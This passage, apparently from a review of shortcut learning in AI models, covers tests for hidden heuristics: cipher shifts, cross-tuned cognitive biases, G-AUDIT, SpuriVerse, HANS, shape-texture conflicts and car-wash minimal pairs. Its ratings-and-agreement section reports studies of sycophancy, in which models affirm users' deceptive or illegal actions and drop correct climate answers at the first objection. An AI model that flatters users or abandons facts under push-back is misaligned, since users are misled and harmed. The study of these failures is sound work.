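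The effect of task frequency was much weaker. On the original test sets, o1 did about as well on rare versions of a task as on common ones, but its scores were so close to perfect that a difference would have been hard to see. When McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder, some differences reappeared. o1 was better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order when every word in the list began with *i*. It was also better at rot-13 than at rot-12 when the messages were less probable.

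The length of o1's hidden reasoning was a more sensitive measure than accuracy. The model scored 100% on acronyms made from the first letters of words and 99.9% on acronyms made from the second letters, but it used far more tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes) on the second kind. Where a provider reports token counts, an assessor can use them to detect that a case runs against a model's default even when the final answer is right.

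Accuracy kept rising with later models. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, tested 25 seven-letter words at each shift from 1 to 25. With a plain instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4o decoded 79.5% of them. OpenAI's o3-mini decoded 93.6% at its lowest reasoning effort and 98.4% at its highest, so the handicap on rare shifts had nearly disappeared in this test. But all the words came from the most probable group, so the test didn't measure the effect of output probability, which was the more persistent effect in o1.

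A model's preference for likely answers can even interfere again when it reasons in text. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, the reasoning model QwQ-32B decoded none of the random-letter messages. It often rejected its own decoding because the result was not English, then ran out of tokens before giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1, tested on one such message, raised the same objection at length but reached the right answer. To test whether a current model still has this default, assessors should therefore use messages that decode to nonsense, since a test with ordinary words will mostly measure how well the model knows the cipher.

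*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) sets up a test of which shift small versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 prefer when they have nothing to decode. The prompts are random strings, so every shift is equally plausible, and any consistent preference for one must come from the model. Running the same prompts on the pretrained and fine-tuned versions would then indicate whether fine-tuning had changed the preference.

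### Swapping the instruction data

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning does not always show which stage of training a default comes from. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, found cases where a default was missing before fine-tuning and present afterward, but fine-tuning was not the cause.

One study examined cognitive biases, the systematic departures from rational judgement that psychologists have catalogued in people. It used two models with public training data and recipes, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. On one measure of belief bias, the influence of prior knowledge on judgements about whether an argument is valid, both pretrained models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After each model's own fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Someone comparing the scores before and after fine-tuning would attribute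 the difference to the instruction data.

Itzhak and colleagues tested this by swapping the models' instruction data, a method they call cross-tuning. T5 is usually tuned on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format, and OLMo on Tulu-2, which consists largely of conversations with several turns. The researchers fine-tuned each model on each dataset with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, for a total of twelve models.

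They then scored every model on 32 biases. For each bias, they compared answers to a neutral prompt with answers to one that contained a biasing element. To test anchoring, they asked what share of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether the share should be more than 74%. The bias score is the average difference between the two sets of answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Thirty of the biases came from an existing benchmark with 1,000 test cases for each.

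The seeds mattered somewhat. The score for a single bias could be near zero with one seed and much higher with another, and on average bias scores varied slightly more than scores on a test of factual knowledge. Averaged over three seeds, bias scores correlated with those of the original, fully fine-tuned models at 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5). Itzhak and colleagues call these correlations strong, but they leave most of the variation unexplained. A bias found in only one training run may therefore come from the seed rather than the data.

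To compare whole patterns of bias, the researchers combined each model's 32 scores into a "bias vector". These vectors should cluster by instruction dataset if instruction data determines biases, and by pretrained base if pretraining does.

| Grouping of the models | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
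| By instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| At random | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

The silhouette score measures how much closer each model is to its own group than to the other, with 1 meaning perfect separation. Grouping by pretrained model beat grouping by instruction data on every measure. A clustering algorithm that saw no labels also grouped the models by pretrained model, with two exceptions, when it used detailed scores for each scenario. On the two biases where OLMo and T5 had opposite signs, most of the cross-tuned models kept the sign of their pretrained base. So the instruction data had brought out a tendency whose direction was already fixed, even though the pretrained models hardly showed it.

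Models with different pretrained bases were only about 12% further apart than models with the same base, compared with about 4% for instruction data. In the detailed scores, grouping by instruction data was also better than chance. Pretraining explains more of the pattern than instruction data does, but a silhouette score of 0.104 means the groups overlap a lot, and knowing the pretrained model isn't enough to predict a particular bias with confidence.

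Another limit is that OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining data, so "pretraining" here covers everything about the base model. Both models are also small and old by current standards. To save computing power, the researchers used low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Both shortcuts could have made the instruction data's effect look weaker than it is. But the researchers checked that each model gained at least 85% as much on the knowledge test as full fine-tuning would have given it. They also found the same pattern in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fully fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, another collection of conversations, so the low-rank method is unlikely to explain the whole result. The main experiment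 swapped only instruction data, so it doesn't measure how far reward training can move a bias.

The result gives assessors a reason to test related products together. A bias found in one chatbot may also appear in others built on the same pretrained model, even if their makers used quite different instructions, so switching to another fine-tuned version of that model may well not avoid it.

### Ratings and agreement with the user

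Reward training often starts with people comparing pairs of answers. A second network learns to predict which answer they would choose, and the optimiser adjusts the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Anything that raises those ratings can become a default, whether or not it improves the answers.

Agreement with the user is a cue of this kind. Suppose, for illustration, that users state an opinion in 100 conversations and are right in 90 of them. A model that always agrees is right 90 times without checking anything. If raters prefer the true answer in six of the other ten conversations, a model that checks the facts wins only two more comparisons in 100 than it loses, a weak signal. If they prefer the agreeable answer in six of the ten, because it is pleasant or because they share the user's mistake, training teaches the model to agree with users even when they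 are wrong.

Writing long answers could become a default in the same way. If raters favour longer answers because these tend to cover more, a model can raise its ratings by adding words, which is easier than adding content. It would then probably give long answers even to questions that need only one line.

The best evidence that people would reward agreement comes from a study of personal advice, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a flattering model left participants less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict. Participants were also more likely to trust and prefer the flattering answers, according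 to The Daily Star's *AI gives flattering but harmful advice, Stanford study finds*. Developers who train on such preferences would be training for flattery. The study establishes this incentive but doesn't show that it caused the 11 models' behaviour, some of which could also have been learned from polite text.

A more controlled comparison shows that later training can at least increase agreement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five models to sound warmer and compared each with its original. The warm versions made significantly more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. Most models call it a hoax when asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, but in one of the paper's examples, a warm model began by calling coughing "an interesting response". Each pair was identical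 up to the retraining, so pretraining cannot explain the difference. But the researchers trained for tone, and a tone people like is only one of the things that ratings might favour.

In November 2026 UNESCO and University College London published a report, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, that included a test of how models respond when a user objects. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with plain disagreement, then with claims of expertise, and finally with fabricated evidence. Every model changed some of its answers, and about eight in ten of those changes came at the first objection.

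That last figure is a share of the answers that changed, not of all challenged answers. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. If that drop consists of correct answers turning wrong, about a third of all answers changed, and roughly 25 to 28 in every 100 changed at the first objection. An expert's claim or new evidence can be a good reason to reconsider, but "I don't think that is right" contains hardly any information about the climate. When that is enough to reverse an answer, the model is most likely responding to the objection itself.

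EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026) reports that UNESCO linked the pattern to training incentives that reward agreement. This explanation is plausible, but comparing finished models cannot confirm it. That would require testing the same model with the same objections before and after reward training, and ideally also testing a third version trained on ratings from people who had checked the facts. If reward training is the source, the default should also appear on any subject outside climate science where users can be mistaken and would rather not be told.

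### Heuristics that save effort and heuristics copied from people

Identifying the stage at which a default arose does not explain why the model acquired it. Mukherjee and Chang (2024), in *Heuristic Reasoning in AI*, distinguish two reasons. A model uses a heuristic instrumentally if it has learned to take a shortcut when computation is scarce or precision is unnecessary, and to do the full work otherwise. It has acquired a heuristic mimetically if it copied the pattern from human text, in which case the heuristic should appear whether or not it saves effort. In their example, a model has learned to play both noughts and crosses and 100-dimensional chess. An instrumental heuristic would appear only in the chess, where full analysis is infeasible, while a copied one could appear in both games.

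Their main evidence of copying concerns the conjunction fallacy. In the classic example, people read a description of Linda, a politically active former philosophy student, and many judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Mukherjee and Chang ran three versions in 2024, with 100 trials each:

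- With the original problem and only the name changed, the model chose the impossible option in 0% of trials.
- In the second version, a separate copy of the model invented a person's name, occupation and interest, and wrote two sentences on the interest. Told that this person had written the sentences, the model judged the occupation and interest together more likely than the occupation alone in 73% of trials.
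- In the third version, the question was whether someone with the occupation, or someone with both the occupation and the interest, was more likely to have written the text. The model chose the second option in 96% of trials.

Mukherjee and Chang conclude that the model recognised the famous problem and had otherwise absorbed the human habit of judging probability by resemblance. The 73% supports this well. The 96% is harder to interpret because the third question has two readings. Given the text, the writer can never be more likely to have both attributes than to have one of them. But a writer with both attributes can easily be more likely to produce the text than a writer known only to have one, since a keen gardener is more likely than the average accountant to write about gardens. On that second reading, the model's answer was correct.

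For instrumental use, the models did a reasoning task based on the Keynesian beauty contest, a game in which players guess what other players will guess. The models analysed the problem exhaustively when resources allowed, but switched abruptly to simple rules under a heavy load.

One way to tell an instrumental heuristic from a copied one is to ask a model the same question at different levels of effort, which reasoning models with adjustable effort, such as o3-mini, make easy. An instrumental heuristic should disappear as effort increases or when the prompt stresses accuracy, so one that persists at every level is probably not there to save effort. A heuristic that disappears could be of either kind, because extra reasoning also gives a model more chances to catch a copied mistake. In Mukherjee and Chang's experiment, the model corrected its choice once they reminded it that anyone who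 fits the narrower description also fits the broader one.

A more decisive test would be to train two small models on the same text, with examples of the human fallacy removed from one copy. A copied heuristic should be missing from the model trained on the filtered text, while an effort-saving one should still appear, because training would produce it even without the examples. Networks can learn shortcuts without a human example. The image classifiers that relied on a bright pixel or a watery background had no human reasoning in their training data to copy.

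Agreement with users doesn't fit neatly into either category. Agreeing may save the work of checking, and people do flatter each other in text, but a model could also learn to agree simply because raters liked it. Changing the ratings is a better test of this default than changing the effort or the text.

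## Finding candidate heuristics in a model

An assessor who has not yet seen a model fail must first guess which cues it uses. Good first guesses include large, vivid features and traces of how people collected the data. Ways to extend this list range from the easiest, which need only the dataset, to the most demanding, which need the model's errors, a second model and human reviewers.

### Predicting the label from the cue alone

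A simple first check is to remove everything except the suspected cue and see how well the cue alone predicts the label. With bird photographs, an assessor could cut out the birds and train a small classifier on what is left. If that classifier is right 90% of the time, a network could greatly lower its loss by using the background. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, cites a case in which the scanner's identity predicted hip fracture labels perfectly.

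This check measures predictivity, but a network can only use a cue that it can extract from the input. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, present a tool called G-AUDIT that tests for both. The team, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, calculates two numbers for every attribute recorded with the data, such as a patient's age or the year of a scan. The first is

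utility = *H*(label) − *H*(label | attribute)

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Utility is the amount by which knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label, adjusted for chance. The second number, detectability, comes from training a network to predict the attribute from the image and measuring how much its predictions reveal about the true value.

A network might also guess an attribute by solving the task itself. For example, if malignant lesions are more common in older patients, recognising malignancy gives some information about age. Where the disease affects how the image looks, the researchers therefore train separate attribute predictors for malignant and benign cases.

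They applied the tool to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 training images of skin lesions.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three attributes are unrelated to the patient. Even after the researchers resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions, a network could recover the original height. Image size can act as a proxy for the camera or the clinic, and clinics differ in how many cancer cases they see.

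A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret alone, so Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much a cue of that strength could hurt a classifier's performance. They added an artificial mark to the images, trained classifiers on images where the mark matched the label to varying degrees, and tested them on images where the mark always indicated the wrong label. When the mark had the same utility as the top three attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. (The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) This is a worst case, because the mark was perfectly detectable and always misleading in the test images. The drop was not measured in a working skin classifier.

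Some attributes with high scores are false leads because the model has good reason to use them. In the team's data on deaths in intensive care, ventilator use was highly detectable, but patients on ventilators are often sicker, so a good model should probably use that fact. The scores don't show whether a model should use an attribute, and Drenkow and colleagues leave that judgment to people who know the field.

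Another kind of false lead is a cue that a network could use but doesn't. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) examined photoacoustic imaging, which combines light pulses with ultrasound to map how tissue absorbs light. The calf images came from 142 healthy people and 153 patients with peripheral artery disease, and were taken on two machines of the same model. The machines left different traces, such as streaks from broken sensors and rings of electrical noise. Even after the images were corrected for these traces, a network could tell the machines apart perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. Detecting the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77.

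When disease and machine were uncorrelated in the training data, the disease classifier did about equally well on images from both machines, although its early layers still contained information about which machine had taken the image. Under the account of availability given earlier, the classifier should have been very likely to use this cue, but the cue became a shortcut only when it also helped to predict the label.

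### Sorting errors into groups

An assessor can collect a trained model's errors, group them by everything known about the cases, and look for what the cases in each group share. Bender and colleagues automated this for a classifier whose training data had a correlation of magnitude 0.5 between imaging machine and disease. If the data had equal numbers of images from each machine, and equal numbers with and without the disease, three quarters of the images from one machine would show the disease, compared with one quarter from the other.

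The resulting classifier leaned towards "diseased" for images from the first machine, where it made more false alarms, and towards "healthy" for images from the second, where it missed more cases. This is the pattern expected of a classifier that goes by the machine. If the second machine had only taken worse pictures, both kinds of error should have been more common on its images. The bias was already visible at a correlation of 0.25, and at a correlation of 1 the answers depended only on the machine.

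Sorting errors works badly when the test data contain the same correlation as the training data, because the shortcut then produces few errors. The classifier trained on correlated data scored well on such test sets, and its AUC fell only when the researchers weakened or reversed the link between machine and disease. Sorting errors also misses correct answers that the model reached for the wrong reason.

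Trying many ways to group a model's errors can produce false leads. If an assessor checks 20 independent groupings that have no real effect, each at the usual 5% significance level, the probability that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known example from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis that did not correct for multiple comparisons found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. An assessor can guard against false leads by looking for groups in half of the errors and checking them on the other half.

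### Hiding or replacing parts of the input

If removing the bird from a picture leaves the model's answer unchanged but changing the background alters it, the model is probably relying on the background. The experiments that joined digits to vehicles used this method. An assessor can use it without a record of the cue by moving a patch across the picture and noting where the answer changes.

Covering part of an input to find a cue works best when the cue is in one place. In photoacoustic images, the traces left by the imaging machine were spread out. Bender and colleagues trained networks to identify the machine from smaller and smaller pieces of the image. Given a square of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the original area, a network still reached an AUC of 0.98 using all six wavelengths of light, and 0.74 using only one. Covering any single part of such an image would leave plenty of the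 cue elsewhere. The same problem arises when two separate cues each suffice for the answer, because hiding only one doesn't change the answer.

A covered picture is also unlike anything in the training data. A grey rectangle can change a network's output whatever was underneath, which makes an irrelevant region look important. Covering an equally large area elsewhere, or filling the gap with a piece of another photograph, gives a fairer comparison. Another solution is to retrain on the altered data. *Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* does this for programs that predict which proteins interact, changing the data or model used in training and comparing the new performance with the original. After retraining, the altered data is no longer unfamiliar, but the result describes a new model, which may rely on a cue that the original did not use.

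### Attribution maps

An attribution map scores how much each part of an input contributed to the model's answer. The scores are often calculated from how the output would change if the network's internal values changed slightly. The method needs no masks or retraining, so researchers can apply it to thousands of images quickly.

Bender and colleagues averaged such maps over a balanced test set. When machine and disease were uncorrelated in the training data, the highest scores were in the centre of the image, where the disease should affect the tissue. As the correlation grew, the highest scores shifted to deep, noisy tissue and to the empty area above the skin. At full correlation, an arc appeared that matched one machine's electrical noise. These maps are unusually easy to interpret because the researchers knew where the noise occurred and had an unbiased model for comparison.

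An attribution map usually shows which part of an image a model uses, but not which property of that part. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) demonstrates this with pictures of square and circular frames, which a network classified correctly. In one picture, two square frames covered 270 pixels and a circular one covered 180. Attribution fell on the frames rather than the empty space around them, but someone who did not already know the task would have struggled to infer the network's strategy from this. High scores on the frames are consistent with a rule about area, number or shape. Similarly, if the map of a bird photo has a bright patch over the bird, the network could be using the bird's outline, its colour or the texture of its feathers.

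This ambiguity affects scientific conclusions in X-ray diffraction. X-rays scattered by a crystal form a pattern of peaks whose positions depend on atomic spacing. According to *SPEAR* (2026), many peaks can shift together when a material's composition changes, which makes it hard to use attribution methods to separate the peak that drives a property from one that only varies with it.

Attribution can still help distinguish relevant parts of a diffraction pattern from irrelevant ones. In a study published in *Communications Materials* in October 2026, Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University compared two networks that estimate how much of a titanium alloy, Ti–6Al–4V, is in each of two crystalline phases. According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*, both networks first trained on ordinary photographs, and one then also trained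 on simulated diffraction patterns. The researchers fine-tuned both on the same 250 experimental patterns, and both were highly accurate in conventional tests.

Attention maps and robustness tests showed that the network without simulated training was using background texture and pixel noise, while the network with it relied mainly on the Bragg reflections, the peaks that carry information about the crystal structure. The two networks were equally accurate, and comparing them made the first one's reliance on background and noise easier to spot. A plausible reason for the difference is that simulations made the reflections easy to extract before the network was exposed to noise from any real instrument, though the comparison doesn't isolate this.

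The most troubling error is an attribution map that looks sensible but has nothing to do with what the model learned. Méloux and colleagues cite evidence that feature attribution and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random parameters. A map of a photo may outline a bird only because the bird has sharp edges. An assessor should make the same map for an untrained copy of the network and disregard whatever appears in both.

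### Asking a second model to propose cues

People run out of guesses, especially for a model that answers questions about any kind of picture. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from a model's errors instead and used a language model to suggest what had caused them. They built their catalogue, SpuriVerse, in five steps:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from four existing test collections. It got 11,225 wrong.
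2. They showed GPT-4o its errors and asked which misleading cues could explain them. This produced 1,717 candidate cases. Two members of the team reviewed these and kept 194, correcting the proposed cue where necessary.
3. For each case, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same right answer, one with the cue and one without. For a question about the weather, both scenes might be sunny, but only one would contain a person with an umbrella.
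4. An image generator made ten pictures from each description, 3,880 in all, for about $310. People checked that the pictures matched the descriptions.
5. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max on the pictures. They kept a case if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one model by 30 percentage points or more, which left 124.

The human reviewers rejected 89% of the candidates, so a second model's suggestions are mostly false leads. The request may have contributed, since it described the error to GPT-4o as "most likely due to spurious correlation" and asked for the top two attributes. A model asked this way will tend to give a reason even when there isn't one.

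The last step is a better filter, but not a strict one. With ten pictures on each side, a gap of 30 points is a difference of three pictures. If a model is right 70% of the time with or without a cue, it would still show a gap this large in about 11% of cases. With three models that err independently, at least one would show it in about 30% of cases (fewer if they tend to fail on the same pictures). Some of the 124 entries may therefore be there by chance, and an assessor who needs to be sure about one should retest it with new minimal pairs.

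Most of the cues were everyday associations. The model relied on the most prominent thing in the picture in 37.1% of the cases, and on objects that usually occur together in 33.1%, as when it assumed that a person walking with ski poles was skiing.

### How models scored on SpuriVerse

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the 124 original questions, the 1,240 generated pictures that contain the cue, and 1,240 ordinary questions drawn at random from the same collections. Guessing would give 40.7% accuracy.

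No model beat guessing on the originals. The best two, versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, scored 37.9%, and GPT-4o scored 15.3%. The researchers had picked these questions because GPT-4o got them wrong, so the selection itself lowered its score, and other models are likely to share some of its weaknesses. The generated pictures give a fairer measure, particularly for the 12 models not used to choose the cases. On these pictures, o4-mini did best with 51.5% and o3 scored 50.0%, compared with 82.0% and 85.5% on ordinary questions. The questions in the two sets differ, so the cues may not explain the whole gap.

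Asking models to reason step by step helped little. Warning them about misleading features helped more, raising GPT-4o's score on the originals from 16.1% to 41.9% in a separate run. Newer models may well do better, but researchers can repeat the procedure on those models' errors.

The researchers also fine-tuned two smaller models and tested them on cues that were not in the fine-tuning data. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five splits of the cases.

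| Fine-tuned on | Llama, unseen cues | Qwen, unseen cues | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6 | 35.2 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Original cases | 59.2 | 45.6 | 66.5 | 81.4 |
| Generated pictures with cues | 80.0 | 78.4 | 56.8 | 67.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 34.4 | 71.2 | 79.8 |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 74.5 |

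Training on generated pictures roughly doubled accuracy on unseen cues but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 16.6 points (Llama) and 14.0 points (Qwen). Adding ordinary questions to the training data recovered about half of that loss but reduced the gain on unseen cues. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general ability to avoid relying on the dominant cue, and that some of their earlier accuracy on ordinary questions had come from shortcuts.

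A model could also get these numbers by learning to reject the obvious answer, because the cue suggests the wrong answer in every generated picture that has one. That would be a new shortcut, and it would cause errors on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Pictures with a truthful cue, such as an umbrella in the rain, would separate the two explanations, because a model that uses the whole scene would still answer "rainy" and one that rejects the obvious answer would not.

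### Cues that nobody can describe

SpuriVerse could include a cue only if GPT-4o or a reviewer could put it into words and an image generator could draw it. An umbrella meets both conditions, but the noise of a particular sensor probably meets neither. SpuriVerse also started from GPT-4o's errors, so it omits any shortcut that always gave GPT-4o the right answer.

G-AUDIT, too, can only examine attributes that someone recorded. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reports that one skin classifier produced 40% more false positives when clinicians had drawn markings on the skin. The ISIC audit did not include these markings as an attribute, so G-AUDIT could detect their influence only indirectly, for example if clinics that use markings also use a particular camera.

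The photoacoustic research shows that finding a shortcut depends on which attributes people think to check. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025) had already identified patient sex as a shortcut in photoacoustic images. The later study measured how strongly the images depended on each attribute, on a scale where 0 means no dependence. The score was 0.189 for the machine even after correction and 0.103 for sex, so checking only sex would have missed the stronger cue. The researchers could examine the machine only because the clinical records included it.

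Bender and colleagues warn that even data from a single machine can contain a shortcut, since sensors wear out and software changes. If a clinic scans its patients one year and its healthy volunteers the next, the age of the sensors predicts the disease. Without a maintenance log, nobody could sort the errors by sensor wear, and the noise might be too faint to notice in a map. Testing the model on scans from another machine could still expose the problem, because accuracy would fall even if no one could identify the cue.

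## Testing whether a cue decides the answer

A cue and the core feature usually point to the same answer, so a right answer doesn't show which of them a model used. An assessor can find out with a controlled test that changes only one of them. If the assessor changes the cue, for example by moving the duck in a photograph from the lake to the grass, the answer should stay the same. It should change if the assessor changes the core feature, for example by replacing the duck with a sparrow and keeping the lake. Pfungst changed only the cue when he took away the questioner's signal to Clever Hans.

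### Sentences built from the same words

A classic test for language models is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019. Its task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). If hypotheses that reuse the premise's words are mostly true in the training data, a model can learn to answer "follows" whenever it finds the same words. HANS targets three versions of this heuristic, which Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, illustrate with pairs like these:

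| The heuristic accepts any hypothesis that is | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | The actor was encouraged by the lawyer. | The actor encouraged the lawyer. |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | The manager near the professor recommended the bankers. | The professor recommended the bankers. |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited. | The student waited. |

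HANS also contains sentences in which the overlapping hypothesis does follow, and it is useful because the two kinds can be compared. Yuan and colleagues gave eight models 3,000 examples for each heuristic, half of each kind. On the third heuristic, when the hypothesis did follow, GPT-4 was right 96.7% of the time and a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was right 95.9% of the time, so a test using only these examples would have rated the two models as nearly equal. When it did not follow, GPT-4 was right 80.0% of the time and Llama 2 only 0.8%. Llama 2 answered "follows" almost regardless of the sentence, and its average over the two halves was no better than guessing.

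Yuan and colleagues also changed a cue without changing the meaning. They added a phrase such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis, which doesn't affect whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. The drop may come from the word "not" or from the oddness of the phrase. When the researchers instead added a phrase without a negation, such as "and red is red", five times, GPT-4 scored 67.4%, so odd text alone can lower accuracy substantially. Isolating the effect of a cue requires a comparison with an equally odd addition that lacks it, and these two additions also differed in length and position.

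These models date from 2023, so the scores say little about current ones, but the design still works.

### Shape against texture

The classic test for images puts two conflicting cues in one picture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) proposed that convolutional networks, then the standard design for image classifiers, recognise objects more by texture than by shape. The test pictures combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. According to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, four different algorithms labelled such pictures by texture. The article suggests this is partly because far more pixels carry information about texture than about an object's boundary, which makes texture the more available feature, in the terms used earlier.

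*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* describes an earlier version of the test, which used 40 silhouettes, each filled with the surface of a different object. The first choice of VGG-19, a well-known classifier, matched the shape for only 5 of them. But the network seemed to depend more on shape than on texture for artefacts and rigid objects, and more on texture for animals, so a single figure for "texture bias" would have been misleading about both groups.

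When a picture combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, a network's answer may match neither. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, five of the best networks classified such pictures by shape in 35% of trials and by texture in 27%. Their answers matched neither cue in the remaining 38%. The reported texture bias of 44% leaves those trials out, because it is the texture figure divided by the sum of the shape and texture figures. An assessor should therefore report how often the answer matched each cue and how often it matched neither.

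In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a much larger study in the journal *iScience*, comparing more than 200 networks with people. They started with 240 pictures in 48 everyday categories, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). They turned these into black silhouettes, patches of texture such as fur with no outline, and pictures tiled with many copies of an object, which kept the details but destroyed the overall shape. No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions. With only the silhouette, the networks consistently did worse than people.

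Silhouettes test whether a network can use shape when it has no other cue, while a conflict picture, such as the cat with elephant skin, tests which cue decides the answer when shape and texture conflict. A network could pass the silhouette test and still rely on texture in ordinary photographs. The new result is therefore evidence that a wide range of networks are weak at using shape, but it doesn't measure how often texture decides their answers.

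Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, reports that the paper treats the gap as structural rather than a matter of data or scale. A survey of existing networks only weakly supports this, because networks with different designs may have had similar training. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* found that a biologically inspired training regimen produced a much stronger preference for shape than standard training did.

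### The walk to the car wash

A picture with conflicting cues, such as a cat with elephant skin, has no agreed label, so it can show which cue a network relies on but not whether its answer is right. A question that spread on social media in February 2026 can test both. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. In a follow-up test of 53 models, only five answered correctly every time.

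The cue is the short distance, which usually makes walking the better choice. The question doesn't mention that the car has to be at the car wash, which overrules the cue. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this requirement a hidden constraint and points out that the obvious way of scoring such questions has the same flaw as running half of HANS. A model may answer "drive" because the car has to be there, or because it has learned that driving is the safe answer to any question about walking or driving. To tell these apart, an assessor can ask about walking to the same car wash to buy a gift card. The car can then stay at home, so a model that still answers "drive" was not responding to the constraint.

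Each scenario therefore comes in two versions. In the Active version the hidden constraint applies, and in the Removed version an edit to one fact makes it irrelevant. This is a minimal pair, two test items that differ in one fact, chosen so that the right answer changes. The cue stays the same in both. Li and colleagues ask each version several times and calculate two proportions:

- *p*<sub>A</sub> is how often the model chooses the action that the constraint requires (driving) in the Active version, where it is right.
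- *p*<sub>R</sub> is how often it chooses the same action in the Removed version, where it is wrong.

The model's selectivity is the difference:

*S* = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>

A model that always recommends driving when the goal is to wash the car, and walking when the goal is to buy the gift card, has a selectivity of 1. Any model that ignores the constraint has a selectivity of 0, whether it always recommends driving, always recommends walking or picks at random.

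A model can fall short of 1 in two ways. Over-activation is applying the constraint when it is absent, and its rate is *p*<sub>R</sub>. Under-activation is missing the constraint when it is present, and its rate is 1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>. The original car-wash failure is under-activation.

### How much one-sided accuracy overstates

Accuracy on the Active questions alone is *p*<sub>A</sub>. Accuracy on both versions, with equal weight, is the average of *p*<sub>A</sub> and 1 − *p*<sub>R</sub>:

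paired accuracy = (*p*<sub>A</sub> + 1 − *p*<sub>R</sub>) / 2 = (1 + *S*) / 2

Subtracting the paired figure from the one-sided one gives

*p*<sub>A</sub> − (*p*<sub>A</sub> + 1 − *p*<sub>R</sub>) / 2 = (*p*<sub>R</sub> − (1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)) / 2

The right-hand side is the over-activation rate minus the under-activation rate, divided by two. One-sided accuracy therefore overstates the accuracy of a model that wrongly applies constraints more often than it misses them, and understates the accuracy of a model that does the opposite. It is exact only if the two error rates are equal.

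The table shows this for a model that always drives, for two of the ten models that Li and colleagues tested on 100 pairs, and for the people who checked the questions.

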